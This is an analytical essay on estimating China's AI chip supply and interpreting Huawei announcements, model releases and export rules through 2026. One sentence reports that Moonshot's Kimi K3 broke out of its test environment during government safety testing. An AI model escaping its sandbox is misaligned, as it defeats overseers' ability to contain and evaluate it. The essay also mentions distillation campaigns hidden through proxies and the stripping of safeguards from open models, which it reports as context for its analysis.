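Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. The developer sends questions to a stronger model, collects its answers, including its reasoning where possible, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's developer has already run the experiments that made those answers good. An analyst who estimates how many chips a company used from how well its model performs will therefore overestimate the number if the company distilled.

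NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The three American agencies allege that the companies used proxy services to hide their location and shared premium accounts to cut costs. They called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it left out the true cost of this data.

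The amount of distilled data is small next to a training run. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text that DeepSeek used for V3, and at $15 per million tokens they would cost $150,000, which would hardly change the $5.6 million total. Distilled data matters more in fine-tuning, where a small amount of good data can have a large effect. Patel and colleagues point out that DeepSeek taught smaller models to reason with only 800,000 examples. Distillation probably saved Chinese companies research and failed experiments, which DeepSeek's figure excluded anyway, but not much of the main run. Parameters and tokens therefore still give a sound estimate of the computation used to train a distilled model, but test scores do not.

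The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek distilled also fits the original V3 badly. They say DeepSeek used the models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. V3 and R1 were public by January of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of the two models, in which case most of the list is irrelevant to the $5.6 million. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did come out early enough to have been used for the original V3, and in January 2025 Patel and colleagues thought some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models.

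Beijing called the accusations "unfounded", said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Distillation is common, and the agencies call it a legitimate technique, but that doesn't address the charge that Chinese companies disguised who they were to get restricted outputs. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute called the charges "contested allegations". In November 2026 a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The committees had classified briefings but also drew on the agencies' advisory, so their conclusion is only partly independent of it.

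If a company that reports few chips releases a strong model, it may have used distillation, smuggled chips, clever design, or some combination of these. Evidence of distillation weakens the case that it must also have had hidden chips. American officials who accuse the same company of both distillation and smuggling need separate evidence for each.

### From one company to a whole country

Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk extended the method to all of China. His central figures, in H100-equivalents, run as follows:

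| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips busy serving users at any moment | Sum of all uses | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for that work | Divide by 55% utilisation | 431,000 |
| Chips for training | 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed | Add the two | 558,000 |
| All chips | Divide by 20% | 2.8 million |

Business customers are the largest group of users, at 50,000 chips. Corvino started from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens. He assumed an H100 handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, which gives about 41,000 chips. He then guessed at the other American suppliers and put China at 40% of the American total. For China to need 50,000 chips, the American total must have been about 125,000, so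 roughly two-thirds of it was a guess.

For his training estimate, Corvino started with DeepSeek's claim of 2.788 million chip-hours, raised it by half because Chinese laboratories have reasons to understate, and scaled it up to cover five large developers, ten smaller ones and several state bodies. He allowed for failed runs and research, and assumed that training clusters are busy for four months a year. The national estimate therefore depends partly on DeepSeek's doubtful claim, but even if the whole training budget should be twice as large, the final total would rise by only 23%.

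The last step affects the total far more. Corvino divides 558,000 chips by the share of all chips that are in use at a given moment, which he puts at 20%. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, because he had allowed for quiet periods in both serving and training. By his own figures, about 271,000 chips are busy at an average moment, and dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half his published total.

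The calculation does work if 20% is the share of chips in service, but that would mean four out of five Chinese chips are in transit, in reserve or not yet installed. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* described real overcapacity in 2024, including "fake" clusters, but also reported an expectation that it would end in mid-2025. So much idle hardware is hard to reconcile with Chinese companies' requests for millions more American chips.

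The assumed speed of 0.8 million tokens an hour may be even less reliable. A ChinaTalk reader pointed out that China officially claims to process 140 trillion tokens a day. At Corvino's rate, that would take 7.3 million H100s running around the clock, 30 times his figure and more than the top of the supply-side range. Beijing may be exaggerating, but chips probably also handle many tokens much faster than he assumed, especially when running small models or processing text that users supply. In that case, his estimate for business customers is too high. Another possible error is that some requests never reach Chinese chips. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to its Claude models.

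Corvino and his colleague Aqib Zakaria, who made the supply-side count, compared results only after both had finished. That rules out copying, but it doesn't make the estimates fully independent. Corvino took the 20% from conversations and from a range that other people had proposed. If those people had estimated how busy China's chips are by dividing known use by a supply-side count, his method would partly reproduce that count. The two results could also agree easily. His range of 1.9 to 5.6 million covers nearly all of the supply-side range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so they could have agreed even if the true total were twice as high.

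## Judging whether a chip announcement was timed as a signal

Estimates of a country's chip supply can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so officials look for other clues and may be tempted to treat an impressive announcement just before a summit as one. Journalists and analysts have linked four announcements by Huawei or its founder to political events around the same time.

| Date | Announcement | Nearby event |
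|---|---|---|
| Late August 2023 | The Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor | Visit to China by Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary |
| 10 June 2025 | Interview with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, in the *People's Daily* | Second day of US–China trade talks in London |
| 18 September 2025 | First public roadmap for Huawei's Ascend AI chips | Phone call between Trump and Xi on 19 September |
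| 17 September 2026 | The Atlas 960, a system that links thousands of AI chips, and plans for the Ascend 970 and 980 | Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September |

### How often dates match by chance

Suppose an analyst counts a match whenever a chip announcement comes within seven days before or after a political event. Each event then has a 15-day window. Twelve events a year with windows that don't overlap cover 180 days, or 49% of the year, so an announcement on a random date would match almost half the time. The United States and China have many such events. In 2026 alone, Trump and Xi scheduled meetings in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and their officials held trade and AI talks in between.

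A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If Huawei times its announcements politically, a match is, say, 95% likely, compared with 49% if it doesn't. The ratio is then 95 ÷ 49, or about 1.9. An analyst who thought there was a 30% chance of deliberate timing has odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.9 gives odds of 0.83, which is a probability of about 45%, so even after a match the analyst should think it slightly more likely that nobody planned the timing.

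Diplomatic meetings cluster, because negotiators usually meet shortly before presidents do. If the twelve windows fell at random and overlapped, they would cover about 40% of the year. An announcement falling inside one would then raise the probability of deliberate signaling from 30% to about 50%.

A match within a narrower window is stronger evidence. With one day on either side of each event, the windows cover only 10% of the year. If six in ten politically timed announcements came that close, the likelihood ratio would be about 6 and the probability would rise to 72%. But the analyst has to choose the window before looking at the dates. Someone who notices that a phone went on sale during a visit, and only then chooses the visit as the window, will always find a match. The analyst also has to count the announcements that came near no event. If Chinese chip companies make 20 notable announcements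 a year, about ten will fall within a week of some event by chance, and newspapers will mention the event when they report those ten.

Since the date alone proves little, an analyst should also ask whether it was set long in advance, whether the announcement revealed the kind of details that were previously kept secret, and whether officials and state media acted together with the company. It also matters whether outsiders can check the product. Such checks reveal little about motive, but they help test the company's claims, which can be true even if the announcement was timed as a signal.

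### What the teardown of the Mate 60 Pro proved

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale without warning, so it could have chosen the week of Raimondo's visit. TechCentral described a "frenzy" on social media and in the state media, where some people pointed out the coincidence, but excitement after a launch doesn't show that anyone planned the date. Huawei also had a good commercial reason to launch before Apple introduced the iPhone 15 two weeks later.

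According to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023), Huawei advertised the phone's satellite calls but gave no information about its processor's power. This omission is only weak evidence against the phone being a political message about chips, because Huawei must have expected foreigners to take it apart, and people believe a discovery more readily than a press release.

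TechInsights, a firm that dismantles electronics to see how they are made, examined the phone within a day. It found a processor that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made with its second-generation 7-nanometre process. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.) The firm wrote in *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* that this was the first time it had found a Chinese foundry commercially using the most advanced process that works without extreme ultraviolet light. Its analyst Dan Hutcheson told Reuters it was a "slap in the face" to the United States.

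The teardown is excellent evidence that SMIC could make this chip, but it doesn't show how many defective ones SMIC threw away. It is weaker evidence about AI chips, which use much larger dies that are more likely to contain a defect. The phone's processor measures 107 square millimetres, while each die in Huawei's 910C AI chip measures about 665. At a defect rate that leaves 30% of the large dies working, about 82% of dies the size of the phone chip would work. A foundry can therefore make plenty of phone chips while struggling to make AI chips.

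### Ren Zhengfei's interview during the London talks

The interview with Ren is the clearest case of state involvement among the four. It ran in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, whose editors choose what goes on the front page and when, so someone in the Party's media apparatus chose the interview's date. AFP's *Huawei founder says chips still lag 'one generation' behind US* (2025) called the interview rare. Global Times carried it in English the same day through an American press-release service, as *The more open the country, the more it will drive our progress* (2025), so the Party evidently wanted foreigners to read it.

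It isn't certain that the editors had the London talks in mind. *Huawei CEO Says Chips Lag Nvidia's but Touts Workarounds*, a Reuters story, reports that American technology restrictions were among the topics there. But in May Washington had warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break its export rules, and the interviewers asked Ren about that near the beginning. The interview could have been a reply to that warning, which would have made sense on any day in June.

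Ren said that Huawei's "single chips are still one generation behind the US" and that Americans had exaggerated its achievements. Schneider (2025), in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, argues that Huawei and Beijing had a strong incentive to play down their abilities, because American negotiators would then see looser controls as a smaller concession. He also points out that Jensen Huang, who wanted to sell Nvidia's chips in China, had the opposite incentive and was describing Huawei as a formidable competitor.

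Ren hardly understated Huawei's position, though he had an incentive to. Huawei's best chip at the time had nearly 80% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia had already moved on to Blackwell, so "one generation behind" was slightly generous to Huawei. Later in the same interview, Ren said there was no need to worry about chips because Huawei could match the best results by stacking chips and linking them in clusters. Schneider noticed the contradiction. It lets each audience take away what it wants, since foreign negotiators can conclude that Huawei is behind and Chinese readers can conclude that it will manage.

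### A conference that happens every September

On 18 September 2025 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, presented the company's AI chip plans through 2028. *China's Huawei hypes up chip and computing power plans* (Goh and Pan, 2025) said people would probably see the announcement as carefully timed, because Trump and Xi were due to meet the next day. The meeting was in fact a phone call, as *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (The Star, 2025) shows.

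Xu was speaking at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference. Huawei Update's *Huawei Connect conference will be held on September 23-26* (2020) shows that it was a late-September event five years earlier, and Obison Erudite's *10th Edition HUAWEI CONNECT 2025* (2025), a blog post from July, gave the exact dates two months ahead. The presidents' call followed trade negotiations that ended in the week of the conference. Huawei would have spoken on that day whether or not it cared about the call, so the match in dates has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and a 30% suspicion that the timing was a signal stays at 30%.

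The same is true of 2026, though Huawei had more notice. On 14 May Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September (Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump invites Xi to White House on September 24*). Huawei (2026) invited customers to Shanghai for 17 to 19 September, almost the same dates as the year before.

A company with a fixed date can still choose what to reveal on it. Huawei had largely stopped talking about its chip business after Washington sanctioned it in 2019, but in the 2025 speech Xu gave launch quarters and speeds for three series of Ascend chips. If such openness is twice as likely from a company that wants to influence a summit as from one that only wants customers, a 30% probability that Huawei wanted to influence the summit rises to 46%. That Monday, Chinese officials had accused Nvidia of breaking the country's anti-monopoly law, and the same week they reportedly ordered large technology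 companies to stop buying its AI chips. Alfred Wu of the National University of Singapore told Reuters that China was trying to show it was doing well, so that Xi could speak to Trump with more confidence.

Those officials may have timed their own moves for the trade talks while Huawei held its usual conference. The roadmap also had a strong commercial purpose. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, said that customers had made many requests since DeepSeek's success, and that the chip roadmap was perhaps their greatest interest. A customer who switches to Ascend has to adapt its software and wants to know that better chips are coming. Xu also repeated a point from his 2024 speech, that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, which someone trying only to impress Washington might have left out. TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap*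 (2026) treats Huawei's move away from secrecy as lasting, and Huawei did publish an updated roadmap the next year, which fits a sales strategy better than a gesture for one phone call.

### What Huawei's numbers show when divided

Nobody could test the roadmap's promises in 2025, but the speech still contained useful evidence. Xu compared the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a machine with up to 8,192 chips that work as one computer, with a system Nvidia planned for 2026. Huawei's would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times the computing power, so each Huawei chip would have about 12% of the power of each Nvidia processor. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's English-language channel, repeated Xu's claim that a cluster of 500,000 Huawei chips would have 2.5 times the scale of Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI, and 1.3 times its computing power. That implies each Huawei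 chip would have about half the power of the chips in Colossus.

Xu also said that Huawei now had its own high-bandwidth memory. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* reported that SemiAnalysis had just identified that memory as Huawei's main bottleneck and had noticed that Beijing was asking for looser memory restrictions in trade talks. A government's requests in negotiations are probably a better guide to its weaknesses than its companies' announcements. A year later, Xu's claim had partly held up. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the Ascend 950 chips use memory Huawei designed, but that the company had given few details of production. Huawei had also raised the price of the 950DT, the version with faster memory, by 60% and blamed tight supplies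 of components.

The September 2026 announcement contained less news than the coverage suggested. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) listed plans for the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, but Xu had already announced the 970 a year earlier. The news was the 980 and earlier launch dates for two other chips. NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) reported that Huawei had moved the 960DT, its next training chip, from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and the 960PR, for inference, to the third quarter.

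Huawei had also lowered its performance claims for the Atlas 960. In 2025 Xu promised three times the training speed of the Atlas 950 and four times the inference speed. The 2026 figures were 2.3 and 2.5 times, though they may rest on different tests, since they refer to models with 10 trillion parameters. The number of chips in one system may also have fallen, from 15,488 in the 2025 plan to a maximum of 4,000, although the two figures may describe different configurations. An early launch matters less if the machine is smaller or slower than the one Huawei originally promised.

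Errors in the reporting could also mislead readers. NDTV Profit wrote that Huawei had sold more than 1,000 Atlas 950 systems. A thousand full-sized ones would contain 8.2 million chips, over five times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) shows that the thousand are older systems built from the 910C. At up to 384 chips each, they contain at most about 400,000 chips, well below ChinaTalk's estimate of 650,000 910Cs.

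George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the Associated Press that the timing showed Beijing's "confidence and ambition". Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) covered the launch mainly as a business story about larger AI models needing more computing power. Li's *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (2026) covered a more political occasion in July, when Huawei first displayed the Atlas 950 in public at a Shanghai AI conference that Xi opened. Visitors could see the cabinets but couldn't measure their speed. The next good test is the 960DT, which customers should be able to buy by the end of March 2027 if Huawei was honest about the new date.

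### The machine that Beijing kept quiet about

To make the densest chips, a foundry needs a lithography machine that prints circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. It was producing EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

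Recruits worked under false names, and Huawei kept its own teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. The Chinese authorities and Huawei didn't respond to Reuters. The team had finished the prototype in early 2025, before Ren's interview and Xu's roadmap. An analyst who relied on public announcements would have missed it for most of a year, while Huawei seemed to be opening up.

Green and Long's reasoning about which secrets are worth keeping explains the difference well. The project depended on parts from old ASML machines, restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, and intermediaries who hid the real buyer. Publicity would have helped Washington and its allies cut off these supplies, whereas the roadmap exposed no supplier. The difference could also have a simpler explanation, that a machine that can't yet make chips is a poor advertisement.

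Reuters relied mainly on two unnamed sources. They may have wanted the project to sound impressive, but they called the prototype crude and doubted the official deadline, which makes their account more believable. In a 2026 article about simpler Chinese-made lithography tools entering production, Reuters still described the EUV machine as years from production. Silence from Beijing is therefore weak evidence that China lacks something, at least where foreign suppliers are involved.

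### Refusing to buy American chips

Governments can also send a message by turning something down. Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 again in August 2025, and within weeks Chinese authorities were telling companies not to buy from Nvidia. A person at one Chinese chip distributor told Reuters that the order came orally. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis suspected that Beijing was pretending not to want the H20 in order to persuade Washington to approve the B30A, a much stronger Blackwell chip. The other possibility is that Beijing really wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

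If the refusal was a tactic, Beijing should have bought eagerly once it was offered a better chip. That December Trump approved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's peak speed, and Beijing still held back. By late 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

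The details fit rationing better than either a bluff or a total ban. According to CNA, The Information reported that Beijing would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference. That protects the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers while giving laboratories chips that domestic suppliers can't yet match. Beijing may still be holding out for Blackwell chips, but it has already given up a great deal of computing power while waiting.

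The chips in Hong Kong that China has forgone are equivalent to an estimated 600,000 H100s. By ChinaTalk's estimates, that is more than all the AI chips China had bought legally and about a fifth of China's total. Black-market prices show that companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow.

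The refusal was therefore a costly signal, but mainly of Beijing's commitment to self-reliance. If China had enough good chips of its own, the price of an H200 server probably would not have tripled. The Hong Kong figure comes from unnamed people, though it is consistent with Washington's approval of nearly 880,000 chips for export. Analysts shouldn't count these chips in China's total while they are in warehouses, but they should remember that Beijing could add a fifth to that total just by issuing import licences.

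### Whether the signals changed American controls

Seven weeks after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, Washington extended its export controls to Nvidia's A800 and H800. If Beijing hoped the phone would convince Americans that the controls were useless, it failed, although US officials may have been preparing the new rules anyway.

The relaxations are harder to interpret. Washington reopened H20 sales about two months after Ren's interview and approved the H200 less than three months after Xu's roadmap. But CNA notes that the H200 decision followed trade negotiations, and Nvidia had been lobbying for access throughout. Huawei's announcements could have had some effect through Nvidia. Schneider describes Huang telling people that Huawei had helped cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%, a figure that The Information found hard to confirm. An impressive Huawei roadmap makes that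 argument more persuasive, whatever Huawei intended.

Chip controls hardly came up at the summit, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), although in September 2026 NDTV Profit had expected them to be near the top of the agenda. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his side had ruled out negotiating over controls that involve national security, and Beijing left the subject out of its list of eight results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found this strange, because Xi used to raise the controls regularly with President Biden. Chan attributed the change to China's growing confidence in its own chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thought that pressure at home kept both sides from admitting to any concession. If Huawei's announcement the week before was meant to win relief from the controls, Chinese negotiators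 made little visible use of it.

On 16 November Washington released its rule on remote access, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. American officials had been complaining that shipments of rare-earth magnets were slow, and China's suspension of an export ban on three other minerals was due to expire on 27 November. The case for deliberate timing is stronger than it was for Huawei's roadmaps in that no annual conference had fixed the date and a government was acting in its own name. But the base rate applies to Washington too, and agencies often publish rules simply when they finish them. The motive also matters less here, since the rule binds exporters and data centres whatever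 the reason for its date.

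## Reading the release of an open-weight model

Nobody outside Huawei could test its chip roadmap, but anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model on the day it appears.

### What published weights prove and what they leave out

A release proves that the model's capabilities existed by that date. Outsiders can write new questions that weren't in the training data, run the model as often as they like and train it further on their own tasks. They can also strip its safeguards to see what it does when it doesn't refuse requests. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing this to the latest open model of Z.ai, a Chinese start-up, takes a few thousand dollars of computing. The developer doesn't control these tests, which can reveal things it would not have chosen to advertise. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed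 export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of the test environment when the British government's AI Security Institute tested it.

Outsiders can also measure how much computing each answer takes, so they can check claims about the cost of running a model, but not the cost of training it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the training data, training code and data-preparation code all stay private. The weights come from the last successful run and don't show which chips were used or how many runs failed.

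Open weights don't show whether the company has a better model. DeepSeek was already using an R1 model when it published V3, a month before it released R1's weights. An open release therefore sets a lower bound on its developer's capabilities.

Some developers now deliberately limit the abilities of the models they release. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. One way to do this is to leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Removing the safeguards from such a model won't give it an ability it never learned, and a low score on hacking tests doesn't show what the company could build. Tests of released models remain a good guide to general skills such as programming, but they are becoming a poor guide to hacking, the skill that worries rival governments most.

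### DeepSeek-R1 on Inauguration Day

The main evidence that DeepSeek timed R1's release for political reasons is the date, 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* also cites a finding by Graphika, a firm that studies online influence campaigns, that social media accounts affiliated with China "amplified and celebrated" the model when it came out. But those accounts would probably have celebrated any strong Chinese model, whatever its release date.

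There are good ordinary explanations for the timing of R1's release. The Lunar New Year holiday began on 28 January, and Chinese companies like to finish projects before it. Moonshot released a reasoning model on the same day as R1, and ByteDance released a new version of Doubao two days later. DeepSeek had published V3, the model R1 was built on, less than four weeks earlier, so R1 was probably the next thing ready. It was also a bad day to seek American attention, because the inauguration filled the news and the stock exchanges were closed for the public holiday.

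Premier Li Qiang also met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and other guests in Beijing that day to discuss a draft of the government's annual report. If DeepSeek did have a politician in mind, it could as easily have been Li as Trump. But Hindustan Times' *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything* describes a company that got most of its money from Liang's hedge fund and "marched to its own beat". Most of the official attention came afterwards. Li told officials that China finally had a model it could be proud of, and Xi met Liang and other technology executives a month after the release. An analyst who first put the chance that DeepSeek had chosen the date for Trump at 30% has no reason to raise it.

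### What R1 did to markets and to officials' beliefs

Investors took a week to react. On 27 January, after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's download chart, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, a record for a single day. Investors feared that AI developers would need far fewer chips than expected.

DeepSeek had already published the $5.6 million training figure with V3, a month before it released R1. Investors could check the claim about R1's quality, and they probably gave the claim about cost too much credit because R1 drew attention to both at once. By July 2025, Nvidia was worth more than it had been before its shares fell that January.

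American intelligence agencies were also "caught off guard", according to Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, in Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. Warner thought they had been doing a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and still had little access to Chinese technology companies.

Yet DeepSeek had hidden very little. It let the public try a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published V3 with a detailed technical report in December. Someone who read DeepSeek's papers and used its website would have been less surprised by R1 than someone waiting for a source inside the company. But Warner's remark is one senator's summary. The agencies' assessments are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether analysts missed the warning or their superiors ignored it.

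The surprise also led to mistakes about what was new. Opening a hearing in April 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte called DeepSeek's arrival "a concerning milestone" and R1 the first reasoning model from outside America (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*). But Alibaba had published the weights of a reasoning model, QwQ, in November 2024. QwQ attracted far less publicity than R1, and officials seem to have relied on publicity to learn of Chinese progress.

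The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) reports that R1 raised fears that China was catching up despite US export controls. The House Select Committee on China responded by recommending broader controls and stricter enforcement. If anyone in Beijing had hoped that a strong model would persuade the Americans to drop the controls, R1 had the opposite effect, at least in Congress.

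### The releases of 2026

DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, at least about two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. A company hoping to influence a summit might well publish that early to give foreign officials time to notice, but a release could easily fall within a window that long by chance. DeepSeek may also have been running late, since The Information had reported in January that it planned to launch V4 in mid-February.

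Other Chinese models followed quickly. The Korea Times lists Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in July, and GLM-5.3 in August. Xi opened Shanghai's big AI conference in July, which may have influenced the timing of K3 and the Qwen preview, but there were also commercial reasons to release then. The conference attracts customers and journalists, and competition gave Moonshot a reason not to wait. K3 ranked third in the world on one index at release and had dropped to ninth by September. A developer whose model stays near the top for only weeks loses a lot by holding it back for a diplomatic occasion.

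A proposed export rule may also explain Chinese releases since October. On 16 October the Chinese Commerce Ministry proposed requiring export licences for the most advanced models but exempted technology that is already public. ChinaTalk noted that this gives companies an incentive to rush out large models before the rule becomes final.

The content of a release can be more informative than its date. Tencent released Hy4 in the first half of November, shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. The meeting might explain the date, but not why Tencent had weakened the model's hacking abilities. The ministry's proposal could explain both, because it would also ban the export of some AI tools for attacking computer systems.

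### Is open release a state strategy?

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China concluded that open-weight distribution is "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", supported by state policy and capital. They cite a call by the State Council, China's cabinet, for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers bear heavy losses. Some companies have begun to demand separate agreements from large commercial users, and the committees see this as the stage where Beijing's strategy starts to bring returns.

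The directive is good evidence that the government wants open release, but not that the idea came from the government. If the committees mean the State Council's "AI Plus" directive of August 2025, which called for internationally influential open-source projects, it came seven months after R1. The academy's researchers may have been describing what they saw companies doing, and researchers everywhere propose strategies that governments never adopt. The new licence terms fit just as well with an ordinary business plan of giving a product away until customers rely on it and then charging the biggest ones.

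The subsidies are the committees' best evidence. They let companies keep prices low for longer and give officials influence over the recipients. But DeepSeek, whose success did the most to make open release attractive, funded itself.

Much of the committees' own investigation concerned American buyers, who can't know why Chinese companies publish their weights. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, supplied documents and briefings. According to Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, all three said they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren also cites a figure from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in its American customers' requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.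 Customers of such a service are shopping around, so the share elsewhere could be much lower. But the figure also misses some open-weight use, because OpenRouter doesn't handle the requests of companies that download a model and run it themselves.

Chinese companies have good reasons to release open weights without any order from Beijing. ChinaTalk argues that publishing weights won Chinese laboratories trust and users around the world, at the expense of revenue. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements and improvements attract more users. Outside developers had built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026. Few people would attribute Meta's earlier release of its Llama models, which many Chinese companies relied on in early 2024, to an American government strategy.

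The Chinese government has its own reasons to favor open models. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Select Committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work). Free models help Chinese factories and offices and win customers abroad.

The public evidence best fits the view that Chinese companies began releasing open-weight models for commercial reasons, and that the state later adopted the practice and now pays for it. The committees received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex, so they may know more. But their chairmen also recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, and a ban is easier to defend if every download serves Beijing's plan. Until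 there is better evidence, analysts should read a release as information about the company that made the model rather than as a message from the Chinese government.

The dependence is also weaker than the committees' comparison with Huawei's network equipment suggests. Beijing could stop new versions from reaching American companies, but it can't take back weights they have already downloaded. The committees' warning that replacing a model can take months of work is better founded.

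### Chinese limits on release

In July 2026 The Straits Times published a Reuters report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, which said officials had discussed limiting overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and the government had not made a decision.

Under the October proposal, the first public step, a Chinese company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions: training took at least 10^26 calculations, the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest training runs had used about a fifth of that. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters.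 Companies could avoid the parameter threshold by building models just below it, so analysts who later see many Chinese models with 1.9 trillion parameters shouldn't assume that Chinese laboratories can't build larger ones.

So far only a registration requirement is in force. Companies must notify the ministry before they export any listed technology, including by licensing it to foreign users. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis from late November, describes the scope of both the registration and the proposed licences as unsettled. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the government intends to offer streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports.

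DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the requirement took effect. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster for this, and the broadcaster has an interest in making the rule look harmless. Still, a government that wanted to stop open releases is unlikely to have begun by publicising two approvals.

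None of this confirms that Beijing has blocked the release of a model. There is better evidence that some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its latest Qwen flagship without releasing the weights. But the company had also withheld the weights of its top Qwen models in 2025, well before the ministry's proposal, so the decision may have been purely commercial.

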